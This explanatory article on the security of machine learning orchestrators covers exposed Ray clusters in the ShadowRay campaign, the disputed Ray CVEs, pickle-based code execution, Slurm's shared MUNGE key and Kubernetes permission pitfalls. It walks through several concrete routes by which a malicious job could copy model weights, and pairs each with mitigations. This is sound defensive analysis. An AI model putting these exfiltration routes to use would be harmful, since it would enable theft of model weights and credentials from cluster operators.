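# Exposed Ray clusters and the privileges of machine learning job orchestrators

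## How an orchestrator brings code to the machines that hold model weights

A machine learning job orchestrator is software that accepts programs from users and chooses which machines to run them on, then starts them. Companies and universities use orchestrators to share a cluster, a group of networked machines that may hold thousands of accelerators (GPUs and similar chips that do neural network arithmetic). A job is a program submitted by a user, a node is a machine in the cluster, and the scheduler is the part of the orchestrator that decides which node runs which job. Ray is an open-source orchestrator that spreads Python programs over many nodes. Slurm and Kubernetes are other examples.

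The same clusters train and serve AI models, so they also hold model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever copies the weights can run the model without having paid to train it. To do its job, an orchestrator must be able to start a program on any node it manages. Attackers have exploited this ability on Ray clusters since at least early 2024, in a campaign that Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised* made public under the name ShadowRay.

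Large models need clusters because they can require more memory than a single server has. A model with one trillion weights, at two bytes each, fills 2 terabytes. A typical server of the early 2020s has eight accelerators with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or 640 gigabytes in all, so it takes at least four such servers to hold the model while it answers queries. Training needs far more memory. A common set-up keeps about sixteen bytes per weight (the weight in two precisions, its gradient and two running averages), which makes 16 terabytes, or 25 servers, before any intermediate results. Oligo Security says that models like GPT-4 cannot fit in the memory of a single machine. That claim is safer for training than for serving, since eight newer accelerators with 288 gigabytes each could just hold the trillion weights. But a company with many customers runs many copies of its model, so it needs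 many machines anyway.

Without an orchestrator, an engineer would have to log in to each machine, copy the code over, start the processes, give each process the addresses of the others and restart whatever failed. Nishihara, Moritz and Stoica (2025) recall in *Ray is Joining The PyTorch Foundation* that Ray began at the University of California, Berkeley, among graduate students who were spending most of their time on this sort of work. They founded Anyscale in 2019 to develop and sell it. On 22 October 2025 the PyTorch Foundation (2025), part of the Linux Foundation, announced that it would host Ray, which Anyscale had contributed.

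Ray's wide use is hard to doubt, although the evidence here comes from people with a stake in the software. The foundation counted 237 million downloads of Ray, and its announcement includes a statement from Uber that Ray is a core part of the company's platform for training models. Nishihara and colleagues list xAI, Thinking Machines, Apple, ByteDance and JPMorgan among the companies with use cases at Anyscale's 2025 conference. They also write that nearly every open-source framework for reinforcement learning on language models runs on top of Ray. A download count includes repeat installations by automated build systems, and a conference talk does not show whether a company keeps its most valuable weights on a Ray cluster.

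### The parts of a Ray cluster

A Ray cluster has one head node and any number of worker nodes, according to Ray's *Key Concepts*. Every node runs worker processes, which execute users' code, and a background process called the raylet, which manages that node's share of the work. A 2021 draft of *Key Concepts* describes the raylet as shared among all jobs on the cluster.

The head node does everything a worker node does and also runs some processes that exist only once per cluster. One is the Global Control Store (GCS), a database that tracks the nodes and the long-lived workers that Ray calls actors. Another is the autoscaler, which adds worker nodes when jobs request more resources than the cluster has and removes idle ones. Such processes make up the control plane, the services that manage a cluster rather than run its jobs. Ray may place users' work on the head node alongside these services,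 just as it would on any other node, although its documentation advises against this for large clusters.

Each node also has an object store, an area of memory that worker processes use to share data. Workers on the same node can read an object there without copying it. Ray's *Memory Management* gives the default size as 30% of the node's available memory, up to 200 gigabytes. When the store fills up, Ray moves objects to disk.

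Developers use the cluster through a few services on top of these parts. The dashboard is a website for monitoring and debugging the cluster. It shares a server with the Jobs API, Ray's network interface for submitting jobs, and that server listens on port 8265 of the head node by default. Ray's *Security* guide also lists Ray Client, which developers can use to control a remote cluster interactively from a laptop.

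Some operators run Ray inside Kubernetes, which adds a second scheduler. Kubernetes picks a machine for each Ray node, which here is a pod (a group of containers) rather than a whole machine. Ray then picks a Ray node for each piece of work. Ray's *Scheduling on Kubernetes* explains that Ray can allocate only the capacity Kubernetes has already granted.

### One job, from submission to running process

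A job begins as a web request to port 8265, and the sender may be outside the Ray cluster. The request contains an entrypoint, which is a shell command such as `python script.py`, and a runtime environment, which specifies the files and software packages the command needs. According to Ray's *Python SDK Overview*, the files can come from a folder on the sender's computer, or the cluster can fetch them from a location named in the request, such as a Git repository or an Amazon S3 bucket. The server immediately returns a job ID. The sender can then disconnect, and the job will still run until it finishes or fails.

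Ray then runs the command, by default on the head node. If the command is a Python script that uses Ray, its process is the driver, which directs the rest of the job. A user can request a GPU for the command, and Ray will then choose a node that has one. A script that requests no GPU can still use any GPUs on its node, because Ray does not set the environment variable that would restrict which ones it can use. Oligo Security notes that Ray runs jobs of any kind, including plain shell commands.

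So far one process is running on one node. A training script will go on to spread its work over others, typically by marking some of its functions as remote. Ray's *Task Lifecycle*, which describes version 2.48, traces how such a function gets from the driver to another machine:

1. The driver pickles the function, which means that it converts the function to bytes in Python's own storage format, and puts the bytes in the GCS under a key.
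2. Once the data that the function needs as input is available somewhere in the cluster, the driver asks a raylet for a worker. It asks the raylet on its own node or one on a node that already holds the data.
3. The raylet leases a worker process to the driver or replies with the address of another raylet. In the latter case the driver asks there, and so on until it has a worker.
4. The driver sends the worker a description of the task, with the function's identifier and its arguments.
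5. The worker fetches the bytes from the GCS, turns them back into a function and calls it. A small result goes straight back to the driver. A large one goes into the object store, and the driver receives a reference to it.

Ray does not examine what the function does at any step in this sequence. Besides storing addresses, the GCS supplies workers with their code, so anyone able to change the stored bytes could change what runs on the other nodes.

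Ray's scheduler uses the resources a task reserves to decide where to run it, but Ray does not enforce those reservations afterwards. A task that reserves one processor core can start threads on several, and one that declares 500 megabytes of memory can use more. Reservations help programs that stay within them share a machine, but a hostile program can ignore them.

### Where the weights lie

Weights move through several kinds of storage between a training run and a reply to a customer. The main concern at each is whether the weights are plaintext, meaning unencrypted.

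Oligo Security found that clusters for training or fine-tuning usually have access to models on disk or in remote storage such as an S3 bucket. Remote storage holds finished models and checkpoints, the copies that a training program saves at intervals so that it can resume after a failure. Cloud providers commonly encrypt the files they store, which protects against theft of a disk, but the storage service decrypts them for any requester with permission to read. A job with that permission therefore receives plaintext, unless the owner encrypted the weights before uploading them and keeps the key elsewhere.

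Many clusters also have a shared file system that appears as a local folder on every node, because loading a large model from remote storage onto hundreds of nodes at once can be slow. Its disks may also be encrypted, but a program with permission to open the model file still reads plaintext.

To load a model, a process normally reads the file into host memory, the machine's ordinary memory, and copies it from there to the accelerators. Unless the machine has special hardware that encrypts memory, the weights are in plaintext in host memory, and a program with administrator rights on the node can read them from another program's memory. Ray's object store is also part of host memory. In reinforcement learning, one group of processes keeps updating the weights, and another group needs the new version to generate text. Some programs send the update directly between accelerators, while others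 can pass it through the object store. On a node with 500 gigabytes of available memory, the default store gets 150 gigabytes, enough for a model of 70 billion weights at two bytes each. If the store overflows, a copy may also be written to the node's disk.

Weights are eventually loaded into accelerator memory, where they are normally in plaintext because the chip has to multiply with them. When a model is too big for one accelerator, each holds only a slice, so a thief reading the model from accelerator memory would have to gather slices from several nodes and put them together. Copying a checkpoint from storage is much simpler. An orchestrator is useful for either method because it can start a process on every node that holds a slice, and the training and serving jobs it runs need permission to read the weights from storage.

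### Who may submit, what a job may reach, what the orchestrator may do

A cluster's security depends on three separate questions, and it is easy to answer one of them and believe that one has answered all.

Authentication (checking who is making a request) and authorization (deciding what an identified requester may do) determine who may submit a job. In Ray, the main place to check these controls is port 8265. Oligo Security reported that the Jobs API had no authorization when the ShadowRay attacks came to light, so anyone who could reach the port over the network could submit a job.

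What a running job can reach depends on isolation, the barriers that stop one job from reading or changing another's data, and on the credentials that the job finds on its node. In a cloud, these credentials usually come from a cloud role, a set of permissions that the provider attaches to a machine. Code on the machine can typically request temporary credentials for the role from a local network address and present them to the storage service. Kubernetes gives programs identities called service accounts, and a program proves its identity with a token that it can usually read from a file. Oligo Security says that AI clusters also typically hold access tokens for outside services, such as the model-sharing site Hugging Face, in environment variables or readable secrets. A job can therefore open a checkpoint in remote storage even if the person who submitted it has no account there.

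Ray's orchestrator has privileges of its own, whichever user's job is running. Its autoscaler creates and deletes machines, which in a cloud requires a role that permits it. The raylets hand out worker processes on every node, and the GCS supplies the workers with code. With Ray's default settings, a job's entrypoint runs on the head node, next to the control plane, and can also use the head node's cloud role unless the operator prevents this. Anyscale's commercial platform runs its control plane apart from the customer's machines and, on Amazon's cloud, connects to them through cross-account roles that issue temporary credentials.

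A password on the Jobs API would keep strangers out, but it would not restrict an employee's job or a job that accidentally installs a malicious software package, and both would still run with the node's cloud role. Tight limits on jobs do little good once an attacker controls the head node and can use the autoscaler's permissions.

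## What Ray's documentation allows a job to do, and the dispute over whether that is a flaw

According to Ray's security guide, the dashboard, the Jobs API and Ray Client give complete access to the cluster and its underlying machines, and anyone who can connect to their ports can run arbitrary code there. Ray runs a job that searches a storage bucket or installs a rootkit (software that hides an intruder) the same way it runs a tuning experiment.

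The guide says security must be enforced outside the cluster. It makes developers responsible for running only code they trust. Platform providers, the teams or companies that supply the machines, must keep the cluster on an isolated network and control who gets into it. Operators can encrypt the traffic between Ray's components, but the guide does not accept encryption as a substitute for isolating the network.

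Ray can run several people's jobs on a cluster at once, but it does not try to isolate them from each other, and it has no access controls for the developers who share the cluster. According to Ray's *FAQ*, every job has full access to the cluster and all the resources in it. Ray's namespaces group jobs and actors under a label but provide no security guarantee. Ray's developers advise against sharing a cluster in production and recommend starting a separate one for each user.

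Following that advice means waiting for each new cluster to start, and hardware reserved for one user may sit idle. The Chinese financial technology company Ant Group maintains its own version of Ray, and its *Ray Virtual Clusters Overview* explains that the company wanted long-running shared clusters because it had to wait for Kubernetes to supply new pods for each job. Other companies wanted to place jobs side by side to make better use of their machines. Ant Group also quotes a planning document for Ray 3.0 in which Ray's community concedes that clusters "do not provide sufficient isolation between jobs."

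Ray's security guide was nearly the same in August 2026 as in April 2024, except that the later version recommends token authentication, an optional check introduced in Ray 2.52.0.

### Why loading a Python object can run code

Submitting a job is the obvious way to run code on a Ray cluster. Ray's developers warn that code can also run implicitly through cloudpickle, the library Ray uses to serialize functions and other Python objects.

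Most data formats, such as JSON, describe values, and the program that reads the file decides what to do with them. A pickle is closer to a short program, made up of instructions for a small interpreter built into Python. Some instructions supply a number or a piece of text, while others import a function by name and call it with the values supplied so far. Python needs these calls because it can rebuild many objects only by running code. To restore a date, for instance, it calls the date type with a year, a month and a day.

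However, the function in the pickle can be any function that the receiving machine can import, including one that runs shell commands. Python calls the function while loading the object, so a program that checks afterwards whether the object is a date is too late to prevent the call.

An ordinary pickle refers to a function by its name and the file that defines it, so the receiver needs its own copy of that file. Cloudpickle can include the function's compiled code, which lets a function written on a laptop run on a worker node that has never had the script. Ray cannot forbid code in its messages, because it distributes work by sending code.

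A password on the Jobs API would therefore protect only that API. An attacker could still send code to any other port where a Ray process accepts pickled objects. A compromised worker can also attack the driver, because the driver unpickles the results that its workers return.

### Four routes to 800 gigabytes of weights

Suppose a company uses a Ray cluster to serve a model with 400 billion weights at two bytes each, or 800 gigabytes. Two servers with eight 80-gigabyte accelerators each can hold the model, with a 50-gigabyte slice on each accelerator and 30 gigabytes left for its calculations. The company keeps the model's files in a storage bucket and on a shared file system. An employee on another team submits a small data-cleaning job to the same cluster, and one of the packages the job installs is malicious. The malicious code now has several ways to reach the weights, even though nobody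 has broken into anything.

The shared file system is probably the easiest route. Ray's guide to launching clusters on Amazon Web Services (AWS) includes a configuration that attaches one file system to the cluster's nodes and lets every user account read and change it. If the weights are stored there, the cleaning job can open them. Stricter file permissions do not help while both jobs run under the same user account, as Ray's workers on a node normally do. The operator can close this route by attaching the folder with the weights only to the machines or containers that serve the model. Attaching it read-only also prevents a compromised serving process from altering the files.

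Without the shared folder, the job can try the node's cloud role. According to the AWS guide, Ray nodes by default have full permissions for EC2 and S3, Amazon's services for virtual machines and storage, so the job can use the role to download the model from its bucket. Downloading 800 gigabytes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection would take about eleven minutes.

The permissions for virtual machines add to the damage. The security consultancy Bishop Fox (2023) used credentials from a Ray installation to change another machine's start-up configuration, and gained administrator access when that machine started. To keep Ray jobs from reading the weights, an operator can give the Ray nodes a role without access to the bucket that holds them, and give the serving program a separate identity that has access. The autoscaler on the head node still needs permission to create machines, so the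 operator must also keep jobs off the head node or block their access to its credentials.

A third possibility is to go through the serving program itself. Programs that serve large models on Ray often keep the model in actors, Ray's long-lived workers, with one actor for each accelerator. Ray's *Named Actors* explains that a developer can name an actor and that any job in the cluster can then look it up. Each name belongs to a namespace, but a job can specify a namespace other than its own. In the documentation's example, a job in the namespace "fruit" cannot find an actor called "orange" until it specifies the namespace "colors".

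Once the cleaning job has found a serving actor, it can call the actor's methods. A method that generates text does not return the weights, but the actor's process unpickles the arguments of each call, which lets a hostile caller run its own code in the process that holds a 50-gigabyte slice of the model. With access to all sixteen actors, it could collect the whole model. Ray has no permission setting that lets one job call an actor while blocking another job. Leaving an actor unnamed makes it harder to find, but the dependable remedy is a separate Ray cluster for serving, with a firewall between the two clusters.

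A job on the same node as the serving process can also try to read that process's memory. Linux's debugging interface lets one process read another's memory when both run under the same user account. Many versions of Linux limit this to programs that the first process started, but the limit doesn't apply to administrator accounts, and Oligo Security found that many of the compromised clusters it examined ran with administrator privileges. The weights are in host memory at least while the server loads them. After that, the job might have to take control of the serving process to copy that process's slice of the weights back from the accelerator.

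Separate user accounts or containers block this route, if the containers have no administrator rights over the machine. Within a single Ray node, though, workers normally share an account and a container. To keep the two jobs' memory separate, an operator therefore has to run them on different Ray nodes, and in practice in different clusters, because any job can have Ray run work on any node with free capacity.

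Ray's advice to use separate clusters is sound but incomplete. A separate cluster prevents a job from calling the serving actors and, if it is on separate machines, from reading their memory. The job can still reach the files if the operator attaches the same folder to both clusters or gives both the same cloud role. Ray doesn't control those settings, which are in the file system and the cloud account.

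### The disclosures of 2023

In late 2023, security researchers published five flaws in Ray. Oligo Security credits Bishop Fox, the researcher Sierra Haex and Protect AI, which ran huntr, a platform for reporting bugs in AI software. Each flaw received a number in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public list that most security tools use to identify known flaws.

Bishop Fox found three of the flaws in August 2023 and notified Anyscale on 28 August. It allowed 90 days before publication, and near the end of that period it learned that Protect AI had already reported two of them. Protect AI published its findings on 16 November, and Bishop Fox followed on 27 November.

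Four of the flaws were programming errors in the dashboard's web server:

- CVE-2023-6019 let an outsider add shell commands to a request for a processor profile, according to GCVE's *Ray Command Injection in cpu_profile Parameter* (2023).
- CVE-2023-6020 let an outsider read any file on the server through the folder for the website's fixed content, as GitLab's *CVE-2023-6020* (2023) describes.
- CVE-2023-6021 also gave access to files, through a function meant for reading logs. Bishop Fox used it to obtain the private key with which Ray logs in to the other nodes.
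- CVE-2023-48023 let an outsider make the dashboard fetch any web address. Bishop Fox had it request the credentials for the node's cloud role and received them.

Anyscale fixed all four, and Ray 2.8.1, released on 1 December, included the corrections.

For CVE-2023-48022, Bishop Fox reported that the dashboard's interfaces and Ray Client did not authenticate requests, so anyone who could reach them could submit jobs, delete them or read sensitive data. Ray's documentation described an optional mode in which client and server authenticate each other with certificates, but Bishop Fox found that it did not add authorization. An administrator who enabled it still could not give one user permission to view the dashboard and another permission to submit jobs.

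Researchers differed on whether to treat this as a flaw. Bryce Bearchell reported it twice through huntr, and the platform closed both reports because Anyscale considered the behaviour intentional. Protect AI published a module for Metasploit, a widely used toolkit for testing attacks. The module runs code by submitting a job, but Protect AI did not list the missing authentication as a vulnerability.

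OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), an entry in Google's database of flaws in open-source software, reproduces the resulting CVE record. It gives a severity of 9.8 out of 10 and notes that the vendor, Anyscale, considers the report irrelevant because Ray is not intended for use outside a strictly controlled network. MITRE, which manages the CVE catalogue, has marked the record as disputed, but as Oligo Security explains, the CVE Program takes no position on which party to a dispute is correct.

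### Anyscale's argument and the objections to it

Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (30 November 2023) bases its case on Ray's purpose, which is to provide "arbitrary remote code execution (RCE) as-a-service." A user who can send the dashboard a malformed request that runs code can also send it a normal request to run the same code, so the malformed request gains the user nothing. Anyscale therefore preferred to call the four errors bugs rather than vulnerabilities, and it did not consider the missing authentication a bug at all.

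This shows that Ray has to run its users' code, but not that it has to run everybody's. Secure Shell (SSH), the standard tool for controlling a remote computer, also exists to run arbitrary commands, but it authenticates users first. Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022* (2024) points out that the clusters the company hosts in its commercial service have authentication enabled. The claim that a malformed request gains nothing also depends on how an operator has set up the cluster. If a proxy in front of the dashboard let colleagues read logs but blocked job submissions, the error in the log function would have given those colleagues the key to every node.

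Anyscale's next premise is that Ray's security boundary lies outside the cluster, at the network. The company considered adding authentication but decided against it because it feared a "facade of security" in which users might rely on a password and neglect the network. This is its strongest argument. A password would have made no difference in the 800-gigabyte example, because the cleaning job came from a legitimate user. That is a good reason to tell users that authentication is not enough, but a much weaker reason to leave it out, because a stranger who finds an open port gets the same access as a legitimate user without needing an account.

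The network boundary also has to be in place on every cluster, but much of the material people use to set up Ray weakens it. Oligo Security found that many GitHub templates for deploying Ray in a cloud make the dashboard listen on all of a machine's network interfaces and switch on port forwarding, which can expose it to the internet. Oligo also criticized Ray's official Kubernetes guide and KubeRay, the program that manages Ray clusters in Kubernetes, for encouraging users to expose the dashboard. A firewall may still block the port of a service that listens on all interfaces, and a container usually has to listen this way for other machines to reach it. Even so, an operator who follows ordinary setup instructions can end up with only one firewall rule between the Jobs API and the public.

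People behind a firewall may also be untrustworthy, and Bishop Fox advised users not to expose Ray's services even to a local network. Another flaw gave outsiders a way past the firewall. Cybersecurity Help's *#VU119863 Improper authentication in Ray* (2025) describes how a malicious website could use a visitor's browser to send requests to the Jobs API.

Anyscale's remaining premise is that operators have been warned. It wrote that users must prevent access to Ray from untrusted machines, and some projects that build on Ray repeat the warning. The documentation for Isaac Lab, a framework for training robots in simulation, tells users to run its Ray integration only on trusted, isolated networks. But Bishop Fox noted that Anyscale updated its documentation in response to the disclosure to warn of the danger of exposing Ray's services, so people who set up their clusters earlier may have read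 something milder. Oligo Security found that the industry experts it spoke with did not know about the CVE entry or that the dashboard contained a Jobs API. Oligo does not say how many experts it spoke with, and it sells security monitoring, so this is suggestive at most.

There is firmer evidence that the dispute affected security scanners. Many companies use scanners that check their software against lists of known flaws, and according to Oligo Security, many of these scanners ignore disputed entries. When Oligo published its report on the ShadowRay attacks in March 2024, Google's OSV database had no entry for CVE-2023-48022. On 2 April 2024, Google Cloud warned customers in its *Security bulletins* that the flaw might not show up in vulnerability scanners because of the dispute, although attackers were exploiting it.

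Even the entries that exist today differ on which versions are affected. The CVE record lists only 2.6.3 and 2.8.0, the two that Bishop Fox had tested. A scanner that relied on this list would stop flagging Ray once a user upgraded from 2.8.0 to 2.8.1, although the Jobs API still accepted jobs from anyone. GitHub's separate entry, listed in Google's OSV database as *Ray has arbitrary code execution via jobs submission API* (2023), covers every version up to 2.49.2. GitHub published it on 28 November 2023 but did not review it until 30 September 2025. GitHub's automatic alerts to software projects use only reviewed entries, so this one could not have triggered an alert during those 22 months.

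In Anyscale's defence, a complete and undisputed entry would have led scanners that read version numbers to send the same alarm to careful and careless operators, because such scanners cannot tell whether a port is open to the internet. Neither group would have had a corrected version to install. Still, a careful operator could have dismissed the false alarm in a few minutes, and a careless one might have learned for the first time that the port mattered.

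In the November 2023 post, Anyscale accepted that "reasonable minds can differ" on the issue and promised to add authentication in a later release, as an extra layer behind the network boundary. After Oligo Security reported the attacks, the company described the affected clusters as misconfigured and released a program that lists the ports Ray uses on a node and has an outside server try to connect to them. Anyscale acknowledged that the program can miss a port that a firewall makes available under a different number, and that it cannot tell whether the service on an open port is Ray or whether it requires a password.

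Ray 2.52.0 added the promised authentication in 2025, about two years after the disclosures, but users had to switch it on. OSV's *Ray's New Token Authentication is Disabled By Default* (2025), another critical entry, soon followed and classifies that default as a separate vulnerability. The record for CVE-2023-48022 now mentions that customers can choose to use tokens, and it was still marked as disputed in October 2026.

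## What Slurm and Kubernetes may do on a compute node

Slurm and Kubernetes both check who is submitting a job, whereas Ray does so only if an operator has turned on token authentication. Ray's processes, however, can run under an ordinary user account, while Slurm needs root (administrator) rights on every node, as does the program that Kubernetes runs there in a normal installation. Slurm needs root to keep users apart, because a Linux program generally has to run as root to start a process under another user's account.

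### A root process on every Slurm node

Slurm comes from supercomputing, where hundreds of researchers may share one machine. Its central program, slurmctld, queues jobs and allocates nodes to them from a machine called the controller. Each compute node runs slurmd, which starts and stops the jobs there. According to the *Quick Start Administrator Guide* from SchedMD, Slurm's longtime developer, slurmd must run as root because it initiates and manages users' jobs. slurmd can also run under an ordinary account, but then every job runs under that account too, much as in Ray.

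A typical job goes through these steps:

1. The user logs in to a login node, a shared machine for preparing work, and submits a script. An authentication program called MUNGE issues a credential that contains the user's numeric ID.
2. The controller checks the credential, puts the job in a queue and later chooses nodes for it.
3. The controller sends a launch request to slurmd on a chosen node.
4. Slurmd runs the operator's Prolog scripts, which prepare the node. They normally run as root.
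5. A helper process, slurmstepd, starts as root, switches to the user's account and runs the user's script.
6. When the job ends, slurmd runs the operator's Epilog scripts to clean up, again normally as root.

Slurmd accepts a request to launch a batch job only from root or from SlurmUser, the account that runs the controller. A participant named Chris quoted the source code for this check on Slurm's mailing list.

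Each Slurm job runs under its submitter's account, so Linux's ordinary file permissions apply to it. A data-cleaning job cannot open a checkpoint that only the serving team's account may read, and it cannot read the memory of that team's processes. Accounts do not separate two jobs from the same user. Operators can also have Slurm put each job in a control group, a Linux mechanism that limits a job's memory and the GPUs it can use. SchedMD notes that Slurm does not by itself stop users from logging in to nodes allocated to other users, but an optional module does.

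The limits on a job do not cover the scripts that run before and after it, which run outside any control group, according to SchedMD's *Prolog and Epilog Guide*. The GPU cloud company TensorWave offers a managed Slurm service with folders where a customer's administrators can add such scripts. TensorWave's *Custom Prolog and Epilog scripts* says they run as root, so anyone who can write to those folders can become root on the nodes.

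SchedMD recommends running the controller program, slurmctld, under an ordinary account, although its configuration manual gives root as the default. An ordinary account protects the controller's machine better than it protects the compute nodes. In the optional "configless" mode, nodes download their configuration from the controller, including the Prolog and Epilog scripts, and one command pushes new versions to all of them. An attacker who took over slurmctld in this mode could send out a malicious Prolog script and gain root on every node without having root on the controller.

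### The key that all Slurm machines share

MUNGE protects each credential with a secret key, and the receiving machine needs the same key to check it. Any machine that can check credentials can therefore also create them. According to SchedMD's *Authentication Plugins*, the key must be on the controller, the accounting database's machine, every compute node and every machine from which users submit jobs. A cluster with 1,000 compute nodes, one controller, one database machine and two login nodes has 1,004 copies of the key.

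File permissions normally let only MUNGE's own account read the key, but root can read it anyway. SchedMD warns that users with root on a personal workstation that can submit jobs could read the key and then run jobs on the cluster as root.

Someone who stole the key could forge a credential for any user ID, including root. To copy model weights, the thief could submit a job as an engineer who has permission to read them, and the controller would treat the job as the engineer's. The thief could probably also send forged launch requests straight to the compute nodes, and those jobs would never appear in the controller's queue. Using the key still requires a network connection to the cluster, so a firewall helps against someone who has taken the key elsewhere, but not against someone whose job is already running inside the cluster.

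In February 2026 MUNGE's developers disclosed a flaw that could leak this key. According to *CVE-2026-25506 Detail*, in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, an attacker with access to a machine could send MUNGE a message with a false address length. The message overwrites part of MUNGE's memory and lets the attacker extract key material and use it to impersonate any user, including root. The flaw affected versions 0.5 to 0.5.17. On a Slurm cluster, an ordinary job would normally give an attacker the necessary access.

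Tim Wickberg, who directs Slurm's development at NVIDIA, told operators in *MUNGE security issue (CVE-2026-25506)* (2026) to treat the flaw as if it gave local users root. He urged them to install the corrected version and restart MUNGE on all nodes. If operators had updated all but one of the cluster's 1,000 nodes, a job on that node could still have extracted the key that all the nodes share.

Replacing a stolen key is harder than patching MUNGE. Wickberg wrote that there was no safe way to change the MUNGE key while a cluster was running, and he advised against trying as long as operators installed the patch promptly. An operator who suspects a theft therefore has to decide whether a possible break-in justifies stopping every job on the cluster. Slurm's own alternative to MUNGE, available since version 23.11, also depends on a key that every machine shares, but the flaw did not affect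 it. Since version 24.05 it can hold several keys, so operators can replace one without restarting the whole cluster at the same time.

Another 2026 flaw was in slurmstepd, the helper that starts as root and then switches to the user's account. Debian Linux's entry *CVE-2026-65108* describes a buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data into an area of memory than fits there. An attacker can control the overflow while slurmstepd still has root's permissions. Wickberg's *Slurm versions 26.05.4, 25.11.8, and 25.05.9 are now available* explains that an oversized variable in the job's environment triggered it, and users set most of those variables themselves. Some overflows only crash a program, but if this one lets an attacker run code, a user could have gone from a normal job to root on a node, and from there to the shared key. Debian's developers fixed their current release but still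 listed the previous one as vulnerable.

### How Kubernetes starts a pod

A request to run something on a Kubernetes cluster goes to its API server, which authenticates the sender and checks the sender's permissions. The request describes a pod, including its container image, any secrets and folders it needs, and the service account it will run as. Admission rules, if the operator has set any, can reject or change the description before the API server stores it. The scheduler then assigns the pod to a node, where an agent called the kubelet starts its containers.

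In Kubernetes, an operator is a program that creates pods on a user's behalf. KubeRay is an operator, so it needs permission to create pods wherever it manages Ray clusters.

A Kubernetes namespace is a division of the cluster with its own pods, secrets and service accounts. According to Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices*, permission to create pods in a namespace implicitly grants access to its secrets and to the permissions of all its service accounts.

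Suppose the serving team keeps the password for its weights bucket as a Kubernetes secret, and an employee with permission only to create pods works in the same namespace. The API server rejects the employee's direct request for the secret. But if the employee submits a pod whose description names the secret, the API server accepts it, because it checks only whether the employee may create pods. The kubelet then delivers the secret to the pod, and the employee's program reads the password from a file.

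A privileged pod has nearly the same access to its node as root does, and its description can specify which node it runs on. If the employee chooses a node that serves the model, the pod can read the serving process's memory, even though the two run in different containers.

Admission rules can prevent this second kind of attack. Kubernetes includes two rule sets, Baseline and Restricted, that forbid privileged pods, and the project advises enforcing one of them for users who are not fully trusted. Neither set controls which of a namespace's secrets a pod may use, so an operator who wants to limit that needs an additional rule or, more simply, a separate namespace for the serving team. The Kubernetes project advises treating boundaries within a namespace as weak.

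Several other permissions can undo these precautions. A user allowed to create storage volumes can create one that points to the node's own files. A user allowed to edit a namespace's labels may be able to switch it to looser rules. A user with "get" permission on the nodes/proxy resource, which looks read-only, can run commands in every pod on a node. These commands bypass the admission rules and the audit log. The Kubernetes project strengthened its warning about this permission in January 2026.

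Slurm runs a job under the submitter's account, while Kubernetes runs a pod under whatever numeric user ID the pod's description or container image specifies. The Restricted policy only rules out root. If a shared file system relies on numeric IDs to protect the weights, a pod whose namespace has access to that file system could use the ID of the serving team's account.

### Stealing a credential, a node or the controller

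The three orchestrators differ most in how far an attacker can get after a limited break-in. In the table, "controller" means Ray's head node, the machine that runs slurmctld, or the Kubernetes API server. The Kubernetes column applies to the usual setup, where a kubelet's own credential covers only the pods on its node.

| | Ray | Slurm | Kubernetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who authenticates submitters | Nobody by default; Ray or Kubernetes if the operator enables tokens | MUNGE or Slurm's own plug-in | The API server |
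| Account that runs a job | Usually one account for all jobs | The submitter's account | The account that the pod's description or image specifies |
| What separates jobs | Nothing within one Ray cluster | Linux accounts, plus control groups if the operator enables them | Containers, plus namespaces for secrets and service accounts |
| Gain from one user's credential | The whole Ray cluster | That user's files and jobs | The namespaces where the user may create pods; also nodes, if admission rules allow privileged pods |
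| Gain from one node | The whole Ray cluster | The shared key, and with it the whole cluster | The pods on that node and their credentials |
| Gain from the controller | The whole Ray cluster and the autoscaler's cloud role | Every user's account on every node, and often root | Every node and every secret in the cluster |

A hypothetical company has 1,000 nodes and serves the 800-gigabyte model described earlier. Each copy of the model needs two nodes, and the company runs 50 copies, so 100 nodes hold weights. Researchers use the other 900 for unrelated work. An attacker starts with the credential of one researcher, who has no permission to read the weights.

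If all 1,000 machines belong to one Ray cluster, the attacker can already run code on the 100 that serve the model. If the company follows Ray's advice and serves the model from a separate cluster, the attacker gets the 900 research nodes and would need the two clusters to share a folder or a cloud role to reach the other 100.

Under Slurm, the same credential may let the attacker start jobs on any of the 1,000 nodes, but only under the researcher's account, which cannot open the checkpoint. The attacker would therefore next try to get root on any research node. Each one has the shared key, with which the attacker can submit a job as the serving team and copy the checkpoint. The company therefore has to protect the 900 nodes that never hold the weights as carefully as the 100 that do, unless it puts the 100 in a second Slurm cluster with its own key. Dividing a single cluster into partitions,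 which are queues with their own lists of permitted users, would not help because all partitions rely on the same key.

On Kubernetes, the outcome depends more on how the company has configured the cluster. Without admission rules, an attacker with the researcher's credential could create a DaemonSet, which runs a copy of a pod on every node, and make those pods privileged. That single request could give the attacker control of all 1,000 machines. With the Restricted rules and separate namespaces for research and serving, the credential gives the attacker only the research team's secrets.

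Suppose the attacker then escapes from a container and becomes root on one Kubernetes node. If the serving pods have their 100 nodes to themselves, nothing on a research node gives the attacker access to the weights. But many companies run a monitoring program on every node. If its service account can list all the secrets in the cluster, the attacker can take its token from any of the 1,000 nodes and read the serving team's password. So between 100 and 1,000 nodes could expose the weights on Kubernetes, while on a single Slurm cluster all 1,000 always could, as could the login nodes.

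### One orchestrator inside another

Many companies run Ray on top of Slurm or Kubernetes, whose protections do not automatically extend to Ray. When a researcher starts a Ray cluster as a Slurm job, all its processes run under the researcher's account and can do only what the researcher may do. But if the cluster does not require a token, another Slurm user whose job can connect to its ports can run code under the researcher's account, which Slurm's own checks would have prevented.

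Kubernetes can do more for Ray, but mainly when users submit jobs. Since version 2.55.0, Ray can have Kubernetes check each user's token, and an administrator can grant a user access to one Ray cluster but not another. In the setup described in Ray's guide to the feature, all containers in a Ray cluster use the same service account, and KubeRay puts that account's token in each container. So even if two employees submit jobs under their own names, either can read the shared token once their jobs are running.

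Slurm can also schedule work for Kubernetes through the program Slurm-bridge, which creates a placeholder job in Slurm for each Kubernetes workload. According to SchedMD's *User Management in Slurm-bridge*, these placeholders belong to SlurmUser by default. Slurm's per-user limits and records would therefore apply to that one privileged account instead of to the individual users, unless each workload carries a label with its owner's ID.

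### Why a node obeys its controller

Ray is unusual in giving every user the powers of its controller, but the powers themselves are common among job orchestrators. A company that moved from Ray to a well-configured Slurm or Kubernetes cluster would be much safer if a researcher's password were stolen, but an attacker who controlled slurmctld or the Kubernetes API server could still start a program on any of the 100 serving nodes.

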